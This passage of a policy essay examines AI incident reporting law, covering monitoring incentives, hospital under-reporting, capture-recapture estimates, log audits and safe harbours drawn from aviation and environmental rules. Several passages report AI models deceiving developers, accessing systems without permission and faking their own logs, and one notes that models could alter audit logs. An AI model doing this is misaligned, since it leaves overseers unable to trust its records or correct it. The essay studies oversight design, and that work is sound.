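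Lists also go out of date, which is the main argument for letting an agency amend the threshold by rule. In California, changing it currently takes a new statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead make annual recommendations to the legislature about the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident. The threshold therefore can't change in response to an incident in July 2026 until lawmakers act in 2027.

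NHTSA, by contrast, amended its crash reporting order three times in four years without waiting for Congress. It can use this flexibility to remove requirements as well as add them, and its latest amendment dropped the monthly nil reports. A reasonable compromise would let the agency add or remove listed events after public consultation, within statutory limits. It could then drop an event once it is well understood, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

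The deception clause can also delay reports. A developer may need weeks to establish whether a model deceived it and whether the risk materially increased, and current law doesn't require a report until both are true. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reporting is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it first. They suggest that a company file a simple notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, then a thorough account once it has resolved the problem or when officials ask for one.

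The trigger for the notice can then be something the company knows on the first day, such as that a model has accessed a system without permission. A notice would also cost less than a full report. In the earlier near-miss example, silence cost the company $20,000 on average, so a $100,000 report was too expensive even with full legal protection. With the same protection, a $5,000 notice would be worth filing. The agency could then request the full report only for the few notices that need one, which would keep the average cost down and leave its staff time to read what arrives. But it would have to follow up reliably, or companies would learn that they never need to send more than a two-line notice.

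## Making companies look for incidents and checking for missing reports

A two-line notice takes little effort to send, but a company can only report incidents it has noticed. Deadlines under the AI laws start only once the developer knows of an incident or has grounds to believe one has occurred, so a developer that never checks what its models do has nothing to report and misses no deadline.

Even a company that would honestly report any incident it found can save money by not looking. Suppose a company would spend $0.5 million a year to monitor its model, which has a 0.3 chance of an incident that year. The law protects reporters well, so an incident that the company finds and reports costs it only $2.1 million. If the company doesn't monitor the model, it won't notice the incident, but there is a 0.1 chance that the incident surfaces anyway and costs $20 million. The company's expected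 cost for the year is $1.13 million if it monitors the model ($0.5 million plus 0.3 × $2.1 million) and $0.6 million if it doesn't (0.3 × 0.1 × $20 million).

| Change to the case | Cost of looking ($m) | Cost of not looking ($m) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 0.60 | Doesn't look |
| Monitoring is free | 0.63 | 0.60 | Doesn't look |
| A $1m penalty applies if an unnoticed incident surfaces | 1.13 | 0.63 | Doesn't look |
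| A 0.2 chance of a $5m penalty for inadequate monitoring | 1.13 | 1.60 | Looks |
| Cost of a reported incident falls to $0.3m | 0.59 | 0.60 | Looks |
| Each incident it finds helps it avoid $2m of later losses | 0.53 | 0.60 | Looks |

The penalty for inadequate monitoring works because the company risks it every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the company has a 0.2 chance each year of being inspected and caught, any penalty above $2.65 million is enough. If the regulator instead waits until an unnoticed incident surfaces, it can penalize this company in only 3% of years, and the penalty would have to exceed $17.7 million.

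The last row is a reason for optimism, because companies monitor their products partly for their own benefit. A fault they catch early is usually cheaper to fix. But they benefit most from catching faults that annoy paying customers and least from catching those that harm outsiders.

Developers found incidents similar to OpenAI's soon after July 2026, which suggests that searching wasn't very difficult once they had a reason to search. However, some companies may already have known about their incidents and kept quiet.

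### Product testing and the duty to disclose

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models the same problem in product safety. Companies don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Customers know the average risk but can't tell whether a particular company has tested its product. If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because some silent companies haven't tested their products. If disclosure is mandatory, a company must publish whatever it finds, so customers take silence to mean that the product is untested and assume it carries the average risk.

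Suppose a product earns $25 million if customers know it is safe, $9 million if they know it is risky, and $16 million if they assume average risk. (These illustrative figures follow from the model's profit formula when demand is a straight line.) Both test results are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns $17 million on average, compared with $16 million if it doesn't, so the test is worth only $1 million. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can hide a bad result. If half of all companies have tested, a silent company earns about $13.4 million, because customers suspect it may be hiding a bad result. A company that tests earns either $25 million or $13.4 million, an average of $19.2 million, so the test is worth about $5.8 million. A company whose test costs $3 million would therefore run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

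Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. I don't think this carries over well as an argument against mandatory incident reporting.

In the model, voluntary disclosure helps only because companies report more good results, since they never volunteer bad ones. An incident report is always bad news, so an agency would receive nothing from the extra testing.

The model leaves out the possibility that companies fix the faults they find, because its companies choose how carefully to make the product before they learn the risk. An AI developer can often correct a fault after finding it, so looking harder for incidents can prevent harm even if the developer tells nobody.

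Polinsky and Shavell also point out that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier. A rule on AI monitoring could similarly make companies look for known types of failure and miss new ones.

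The result changes under strict liability, where a company must compensate every victim even if it was not careless. Customers then have no reason to worry about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This gives little reassurance about AI, because victims may struggle to prove that a model's output caused the harm, and some never learn that AI was involved.

An earlier model, from *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), is less worrying. Shavell found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Some information only helps one side get a better price, so society loses little if companies gather less of it. But information about incidents is more valuable because it can prevent future incidents.

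### Liability that grows when a company looks

Monitoring can also produce evidence against the company that pays for it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) named this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) develops the argument for cases where a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing however hard it tries to prevent it. Monitoring reduces the company's liability by deterring some employees, but increases it by making the remaining wrongdoing more likely to be discovered.

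In their example, five employees break the rules if the company doesn't monitor, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company does better by not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two violations. Larger fines weaken the incentive to monitor further, because monitoring adds $5 million to the expected fines at $10 million per violation and $50 million at $100 million per violation.

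The argument assumes that the government has some chance of obtaining what the company finds. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own documents and recorded phone calls supplied evidence of alleged wrongdoing. A developer's lawyers could similarly warn that a detailed internal log of harmful chatbot answers might become evidence against the company.

Penalising only companies that fail to monitor would give those that monitor well too little reason to prevent harm or limit a dangerous activity, because they would pay nothing for the harm they still caused. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but remain substantial even for those that do all three well. This approach depends on courts being able to judge what counts as adequate monitoring, although Arlen and Kraakman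 argue that even a poorly specified duty leads to some monitoring.

AI differs from the employer example because a chatbot doesn't behave better out of fear of getting caught. Monitoring reduces AI incidents only if the company uses what it learns to correct the model. If the corrections work well enough to cut five incidents to one, the expected number of fines falls from one to a half, and the company gains from monitoring if monitoring is cheap enough. If the corrections work poorly, the company has the same reason as the employer not to look for incidents.

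In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) objects that American law already offers companies too many rewards and too few penalties. Companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal incentives, and courts give generous discounts for compliance programmes that have failed. Coffee would reserve leniency for objective conduct that deters wrongdoing. An agency can accept both arguments by giving a discount for incidents that a monitoring programme has found and reported, but not for merely having one.

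### Duties to look

Article 72 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. The Act also requires these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, these requirements have no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

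California's law is less specific. It requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework, but the company largely decides how hard to look for them.

A company can also meet a monitoring duty superficially, for example with an automated filter whose alerts nobody reads. An agency could make this harder by asking each quarter how many conversations or agent sessions the company scanned, how many alerts resulted, how many of those a person examined, and how many the company closed without a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers keep records of all safety incidents, including their causes and the response. These records would let someone check the quarterly figures later.

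Lawmakers could also make the reporting deadline run from when a competent developer should have known about the incident. NHTSA's crash order already counts information from any source, but only once it reaches the company. A "should have known" standard would also cover a developer that ignored an obvious way to find out. By itself, this standard is fairly weak because it matters only if the incident comes to light. In the worked case, a $1 million penalty on this basis raises the cost of not looking by just $30,000. The standard also invites hindsight bias, since one complaint among thousands can look like a clear warning after somebody has died. A fairer test would be whether other developers with similar models caught the same kind of failure.

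Written notice from deployers makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance. If the hospital sends the developer a dated complaint about the tenfold dose, the developer can't say a year later that it didn't know. A rule could require every developer to provide an address for such notices and to log each one it receives. An inspector could then compare the developer's log with the hospital's copy.

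### Privacy and open-weight models

To monitor a chatbot, a company has to read what people type or scan it with software. The hospital's conversations contain patients' diagnoses, and staff who think the developer is watching may switch to a tool the hospital hasn't approved. Keeping more conversations for longer also increases the damage if someone steals them.

Software can reduce this problem by scanning conversations on the hospital's own servers and sending the developer only a count and a short description of suspected dosing errors. People would read only the conversations that the software flags, and the hospital could delete the rest after a fixed period. But nobody could then search the deleted conversations for types of failure discovered later.

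Developers mostly can't monitor the use of open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer has no logs. Matias and Zhang mention that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would probably learn about it from the news. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies involved in deploying a model.

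Companies that host open-weight models or build products with them could have a duty to monitor them for incidents. The developer could have a narrower duty to read complaints and security research about its model and to test the released version when someone describes a new failure. If the monitoring duty applied only to models on the developer's own servers, open release would be slightly more attractive to a company that would rather not learn about incidents.

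### What hospital records reveal

Even a company that looks for incidents may not report them, so an agency needs a way to estimate how many reports are missing. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because a patient's medical record exists whether or not anyone files an incident report. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has twice used such records to look for missing reports. Its reviewers went through the records of a national sample of patients in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and listed the events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then checked which of these events the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured.

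| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events in the comparison | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's systems | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Every one of the 189 hospitals in the earlier survey had an incident reporting system, so having a system is very weak evidence of how much it captures. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, staff didn't report about 61% of the events because they didn't think they were reportable, and didn't report another 25% even though they usually reported such events. The private bodies that accredit hospitals did not normally check how hospitals collected reports. HHS OIG found that they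 focused on how hospitals used the information, and checking that can't reveal an event nobody recorded.

Part of the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% may come from a change in method, because the earlier comparison counted staff reports, while the later one also counted other surveillance. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at searching their records without their staff reporting much more. That would still be useful for AI, because it suggests active searching finds events that people don't report.

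Hospitals were as likely to miss severe events as temporary harm, so an AI agency shouldn't assume that the worst incidents will reach it. Hospitals most often missed events because staff defined harm too narrowly. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that they explained these events as known complications or side effects. A developer that calls a dangerous answer a known limitation of its model is using the same reasoning. Only 8% of the missed events were ones that hospitals admitted they should have captured. These explanations come from the hospitals, which had little reason to mention fear of lawsuits.

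HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends common definitions of harm and closer attention from inspectors. The recommendation about inspectors was closed in November 2025 without being implemented, which shows that measuring a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

Hospitals can also capture an event but fail to report it to the government. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 events they captured, but reported only five. States received one of the eight reports they should have received. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. In one case, a patient waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital couldn't confirm whether it had told the state. Confusion about the reporting criteria probably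 explains some of the gap, and 15 events are too few to calculate a precise reporting rate.

The rate of five reports out of 15 also overstates how well the system works, because it leaves out events that hospitals never captured. If the same share of all 266 events was reportable, there should have been about 42 reports, and five is 12% of that. In the earlier sample, hospitals reported three of the 35 events that state rules covered, or 9%.

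An agency could run a similar check on hospitals that use chatbots, but only if the hospitals noted in the medical record when AI contributed to an order. Otherwise, a record might show that a doctor ordered ten times the correct dose and that a nurse stopped it, without showing where the number came from.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Where no such records exist, an agency can use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many it is missing. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

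Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, and researchers who haven't seen those reports find 50 incidents through news stories, court files and interviews. If 15 incidents are on both lists, companies reported 30% of the incidents the researchers found. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, there were about 200 that year.

The same method estimates how many incidents are missing from both lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* multiplies the number of cases found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then divides by the number found on both. Here the result is 45 × 35 ÷ 15, or 105 missing incidents. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 15. A standard formula for the margin of error puts the total number of incidents, recorded or not, between about 130 and 260.

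#### Why linked lists make the total too low

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other, which is often false. Suppose companies reported five of the 15 shared incidents only because a journalist had called to ask about them. Without those calls, there would have been 55 reports and an overlap of ten, giving an estimated total of 275. The 60 reports actually filed would then be about 22% of all incidents instead of 30%. This kind of link increases the overlap, so the method underestimates the total and makes reporting look more complete than it is.

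Public health researchers have the same difficulty. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of mandatory notification in Belgium, took its second list from microbiologists who were themselves required to notify cases. According to the study, this could make notification look more complete than it was.

Two lists can also overlap too much because both contain the most serious cases. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to be reported. The table shows the effect in an invented year with 50 severe and 250 minor incidents.

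| Incidents | Reported | Found independently | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Minor | 30 | 25 | 3 | 250 |
| All, in one calculation | 60 | 50 | 18 | 167 |

Estimating severe and minor incidents separately gives the correct total of 300, while a single estimate for both misses almost half of them. An agency should therefore separate incidents by severity where it has enough cases, although an overlap of three incidents is too small for a reliable estimate.

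A third list helps reveal links between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that used three databases. For AI, the third list might come from complaints that deployers send to developers. If two lists draw on each other, it is better to merge them. The Bohol study merged two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records. An agency could likewise merge news stories with the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on the news.

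The agency also has to wait for late reports to reach the lists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. An estimate for 2027 made in January 2028 would miss many late entries, and some incidents would seem to be on only one list.

Outsiders cannot list some incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer during internal use. The estimated reporting rate of 30% applies to these incidents only if companies report them as often as public ones, which is unlikely. An agency should treat 30% as an upper limit and look inside the companies for the incidents outsiders can't see.

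### Auditing the logs

An audit can find incidents that left traces only in a company's own systems, but reading conversations at random is a poor way to find them. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a reportable incident, an auditor who reads 10,000 has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Starting with customer complaints, security alerts and cases the company investigated and closed without a report is better.

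Suppose an auditor picks 300 of these closed cases at random and finds that none should have been reported. The auditor can then be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the closed cases should have been. For a company with 5,000 closed cases, that still allows for up to about 50 missing reports, so a clean result doesn't prove that reporting is complete.

Auditors can also test a company's monitoring by planting fake incidents. If they plant 40 and the company catches 28, its monitoring detects about 70% of incidents of that kind. The result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to imitate.

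Any of these checks could fail if the model can alter the logs. The models in the July 2026 incident faked parts of their logs, and Matias and Zhang warn that scientists lack reliable methods to minimise the problem of models misleading investigators. A separate system that the model can't write to should therefore record the model's actions.

The auditor's independence matters as much as the audit method. OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine after the July incident, and a company that pays its auditor can do the same in a contract. An audit is more credible if the auditor chooses the sample, has access to the original logs and sends any missing reports directly to the agency. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as having companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify it. Audits of this kind would give officials a way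 to do that verification.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may sign contracts with auditors before they know what those standards require. If the standards cover only written policies, an auditor could approve a company that has never searched its logs. The standards would do more for incident reporting if they required auditors to examine closed cases and compare their findings with the reports the company has filed.

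## Setting penalties for silence and protections for honest reports

Audits make hidden incidents more likely to come to light, but a company will still compare what it would lose if discovered with what it would lose by reporting. It reports when c + sL − b is less than p(L + F), that is, when the filing cost plus its remaining share of the loss, minus any benefit from reporting, is less than the expected cost of silence. Lawmakers have six main tools for changing this comparison.

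| Tool | Effect on the inequality | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for silence | Raises F | Encourages defensive over-reporting and empty reports |
| Reduced penalties for prompt reporters | Lowers s for losses that regulators impose | Weakens deterrence |
| Immunity from enforcement | Removes those losses entirely | Lets some careless companies off |
| Bar on using the report in court | Lowers s for losses from lawsuits | Takes a source of evidence from victims |
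| Confidentiality | Lowers s for losses from customers, rivals and the press | Stops the public from checking the agency's work |
| Intermediary separate from the regulator | Makes a promised reduction in s believable | Needs its own budget, and enforcers may not hear of serious cases |

None of these tools covers everything a developer could lose to regulators, courts and customers.

### Fines for silence

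US laws on data breaches provide some evidence that a reporting duty can work even when the reports go to an official who can sue. A 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices. The wording of the duty also mattered, because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

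These results may not carry over fully to AI. Victims of identity theft often notice strange charges on their accounts, so a hidden breach has a fair chance of coming out. A company that has suffered a breach is also partly a victim, which makes the breach easier to admit.

A law could make a company that hid an incident pay double damages to the victims instead of a fine to the state. If the victims' own losses were $6 million, this would add $6 million to F, and their lawyers would have a reason to look for hidden incidents. But double damages do nothing about near misses, because those have no victims.

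### Reduced penalties and the EPA's audit policy

The EPA's audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, splits a fine into two parts: the profit a company made by breaking the rules, and a further amount that reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions can avoid the second part. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the second part falls by 75%. If a fine is $1 million, of which $200,000 is profit from the violation, a company that meets all nine conditions pays $200,000, and one that meets every condition except systematic discovery pays $400,000.

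Keeping the profit part of the penalty preserves deterrence, because no company can profit by breaking the rules and then confessing. To qualify, the company must also disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and act before a regulator or an outside complainant would probably have found it. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify.

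Companies mostly disclosed minor violations, so Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* questioned the EPA's claim that the number of disclosures showed success. The inequality helps explain the pattern. The EPA can waive its own fine, but it can't stop neighbours from suing over a toxic leak. The discount therefore covers most of what a company loses from a paperwork violation, but much less of what it loses from a serious one.

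In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the inequality, since enforcement raises p and immunity lowers s.

Their later study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.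 This suggests that an AI agency should routinely check every developer and put little trust in promises a company makes while under investigation.

The EPA does not give its penalty discount for violations found through required monitoring. Copying this exclusion into an AI law would be a mistake. If the law also required developers to monitor their models, it would withhold the discount from the incidents that the monitoring was meant to find.

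### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA also enforces the rules they would be admitting they had broken. The agency soon handed the collection of reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or pilots, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

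A pilot who reports a violation to NASA does not get complete immunity. Under the FAA's published terms, the agency can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the pilot to be unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
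- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA removes the names from the reports and sends each reporter a dated receipt, so the pilot keeps the proof of having reported. A separate FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA's terms cover only its own sanctions and don't stop a passenger from suing, although Gailmard and colleagues also list protection from civil liability as part of the system.

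According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. The inequality helps explain why. Suppose a suspension costs a pilot $20,000 in lost pay, there is a 5% chance that the FAA finds out about a mistake, and the form takes half an hour, worth $50. Staying silent then costs the pilot $1,000 on average, while reporting costs only $50 because the FAA controls nearly all of what the pilot could lose and has promised to waive it. An AI agency can't make a developer the same offer, because it doesn't control the developer's losses in court or in the market.

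The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies, which may be a better model for AI developers. A company can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. The EPA's policy also requires companies to correct the violations they disclose.

The exclusion for accidents makes immunity much easier to defend. Under similar terms, the hospital could report the tenfold overdose without risking a fine if the nurse catches it, but the immunity wouldn't apply if the patient receives the dose and dies. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that reporting one's own near misses should not lead to punishment, since nobody was harmed. For the same reason, immunity for near misses takes nothing away from victims.

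### Denmark's air traffic controllers

Denmark tested a stronger version of immunity. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2000, the head of the controllers' association said on national television that these rules discouraged reporting. Denmark also received far fewer reports than Sweden.

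In 2001, the Danish parliament gave air traffic controllers immunity from prosecution and discipline for incidents they reported within 72 hours, unless the incident involved an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. The law also made the reports confidential, and anyone who leaked one could be punished. Reporting remained mandatory, so a controller who didn't report an incident was still breaking the law.

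According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, controllers then filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

| | Year before the law | First year under it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from controllers | 15 | 980 |
| Reports per week, on average | 0.3 | 19 |

Most of the new reports must describe events that would previously have gone unreported, since Danish controllers are very unlikely to have suddenly made 65 times as many mistakes. But the figures don't isolate the effect of immunity, because Naviair also promoted the system and gave controllers feedback on their reports, and the law introduced confidentiality at the same time. The increase in reports also doesn't prove that flying became safer.

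The European Union later adopted a similar approach for all of aviation. Under a 2014 regulation, member states must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law still applies. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

These aviation rules mainly protect individuals. A Danish controller usually had no customers or shareholders to worry about, so protection from prosecution and discipline removed most of the risk of reporting. The same protection would remove much less of the risk for a company like OpenAI, but it might matter a great deal to an engineer deciding whether to tell a manager about a failure.

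### A bar on using the report in court

Hospitals fear lawsuits more than regulators, so US law protects some of their reports from use in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share information about errors, called patient safety work product, with patient safety organisations, independent bodies that analyse it and advise on how to prevent similar errors. Lawyers can't obtain this information or use it in court, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime that a court can't reasonably get elsewhere.

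The Act doesn't protect the facts themselves. A patient's lawyers can still obtain medical records, billing records and any other document that exists separately from the safety system. If the overdosed patient sues, the lawyers can use the medication order and question the nurse under oath, but they can't use the hospital's analysis of why its staff trusted the chatbot.

Hospitals have tried to use this protection to withhold incident reports that state law required them to create, but the supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) held that the Act didn't allow this. An AI law that combines mandatory reports with a protected voluntary channel would raise the same question, so it should specify which documents are mandatory reports and which the voluntary channel protects. Otherwise, companies could send every embarrassing document through the protected channel.

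HHS OIG found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, so they are weak evidence that patients became safer. Protection from lawsuits also can't get staff to report events they don't recognise as harm, which are the events hospitals' own systems most often miss.

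Another law fits the hospital in the example even more closely. When a hospital reports a death or serious injury involving a medical device to the FDA, plaintiffs in a private civil case can't use that report unless the hospital knew it contained something false. The device's manufacturer doesn't get the same protection for its own reports. This difference makes some sense because the manufacturer profits from the device and can fix it, but the manufacturer also has the most to lose from a candid report, and without the protection it has the least reason to make one.

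The 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure requires companies to report attacks and limits how those reports can be used against them. Courts can't admit the report, or any document created solely to prepare it, as evidence, and regulators can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only through the report. The law doesn't protect other company records about the attack. If a company doesn't file a required report, the government can subpoena the information, and these protections don't cover what the company then hands over. An AI law could use the same structure, because it makes reporting promptly clearly better for a company than answering a subpoena later.

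### Confidentiality and a separate intermediary

Confidentiality reduces companies' losses from customer reactions and press coverage, but only if companies trust the agency to keep their names secret. Wei and Heim report that people fear identification even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult or impossible, because an agency can't ask which version of a model failed if it doesn't know which developer to call. It makes more sense for the agency to record the developer's name and hide it from others.

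Collecting reports through a body that can't punish anyone makes the promise more credible. It may also help because, as Wei and Heim note, regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could make them look bad. For example, an agency that has just declared a model safe may not want reports suggesting that it isn't.

But the railways show that an independent intermediary isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run its version. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. One difference is that a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, while railway workers can use their system only if their employer has signed up. Many employers had little reason to join, because they would have to give up some of their power to discipline workers.

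Trout and colleagues recommend that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary, anonymised AI incident database modelled on the aviation system. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. NIST is a reasonable choice because it writes technical standards and doesn't fine companies. Opening the database to individual engineers without their employer's consent would avoid the problem that held back the railway system. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely and almost none of their staff belong to unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

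### What current AI laws protect

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely almost entirely on confidentiality, and none includes a safe harbour or an independent intermediary.

In California, a report sent to the Office of Emergency Services could still reach the people who bring enforcement cases. SB 53 lets the office share reports with other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't bar the Attorney General from using what a report contains. Reports can also reach the Attorneys General of New York and Illinois, so a company's lawyer in any of these states would have to assume that an enforcer might read them.

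The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including in incident reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It gives no general immunity to those who report incidents. When national authorities set fines under the rules for high-risk systems, they must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. Self-reporting can therefore reduce the fine, but the Act doesn't specify by how much. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models requires the Commission to set proportionate fines but doesn't mention self-reporting.

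Under Germany's data protection law, authorities need a company's consent to use its report of a data breach in proceedings to fine it. The rule reflects the principle that nobody should have to supply evidence against themselves. A similar provision in the AI Act would give developers clearer protection than a general duty of confidentiality.

According to a comparison of 11 reporting systems by Gailmard and colleagues, legal protections mostly go to people who report voluntarily. Doctors who volunteer a report about a drug are protected, but the drug's manufacturer, which has to report, is not. The AI laws follow this pattern. Favoring volunteers makes some sense because they can choose not to report, but a company that must report can also hold back by writing as little as possible.

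### Whether protection comes at the victims' expense

Many people will object to protecting a company that has hurt someone, and the objection is serious. If a developer can escape the consequences by reporting an incident to an agency, it has less reason to prevent the next one. Its victims may also lose evidence they need to win compensation. The objection is strongest against immunity from private lawsuits.

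A law can meet much of it by protecting the report while still letting people use the underlying facts in a lawsuit. The family of the overdosed patient could still obtain the chatbot's logs and question the people involved. Reporting would leave the hospital no worse off, and the family would have the same evidence as if the hospital hadn't reported. The family couldn't use the report itself, but without the protection the hospital might never have written it.

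This reply has a gap, because the family may not know that a chatbot was involved. The medical record might show only that a doctor ordered the wrong dose, and keeping the report confidential removes one way the family could have learned more. Lawmakers can fix this by requiring the hospital to tell injured patients, or their families, when an AI system contributed to the harm. They should also require companies to keep the relevant logs, since a right to the facts is of little use if the company has deleted them.

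Disputes over which documents are protected will remain. A company's engineers might write one analysis both to fix the model and to inform the agency. The 2022 cyberattack law protects only documents created solely for the report, so under that rule lawyers could obtain this analysis. That helps victims, but it could also lead companies to write two versions and put the frank one in the protected file. A judge who can inspect disputed documents privately could catch some of this.

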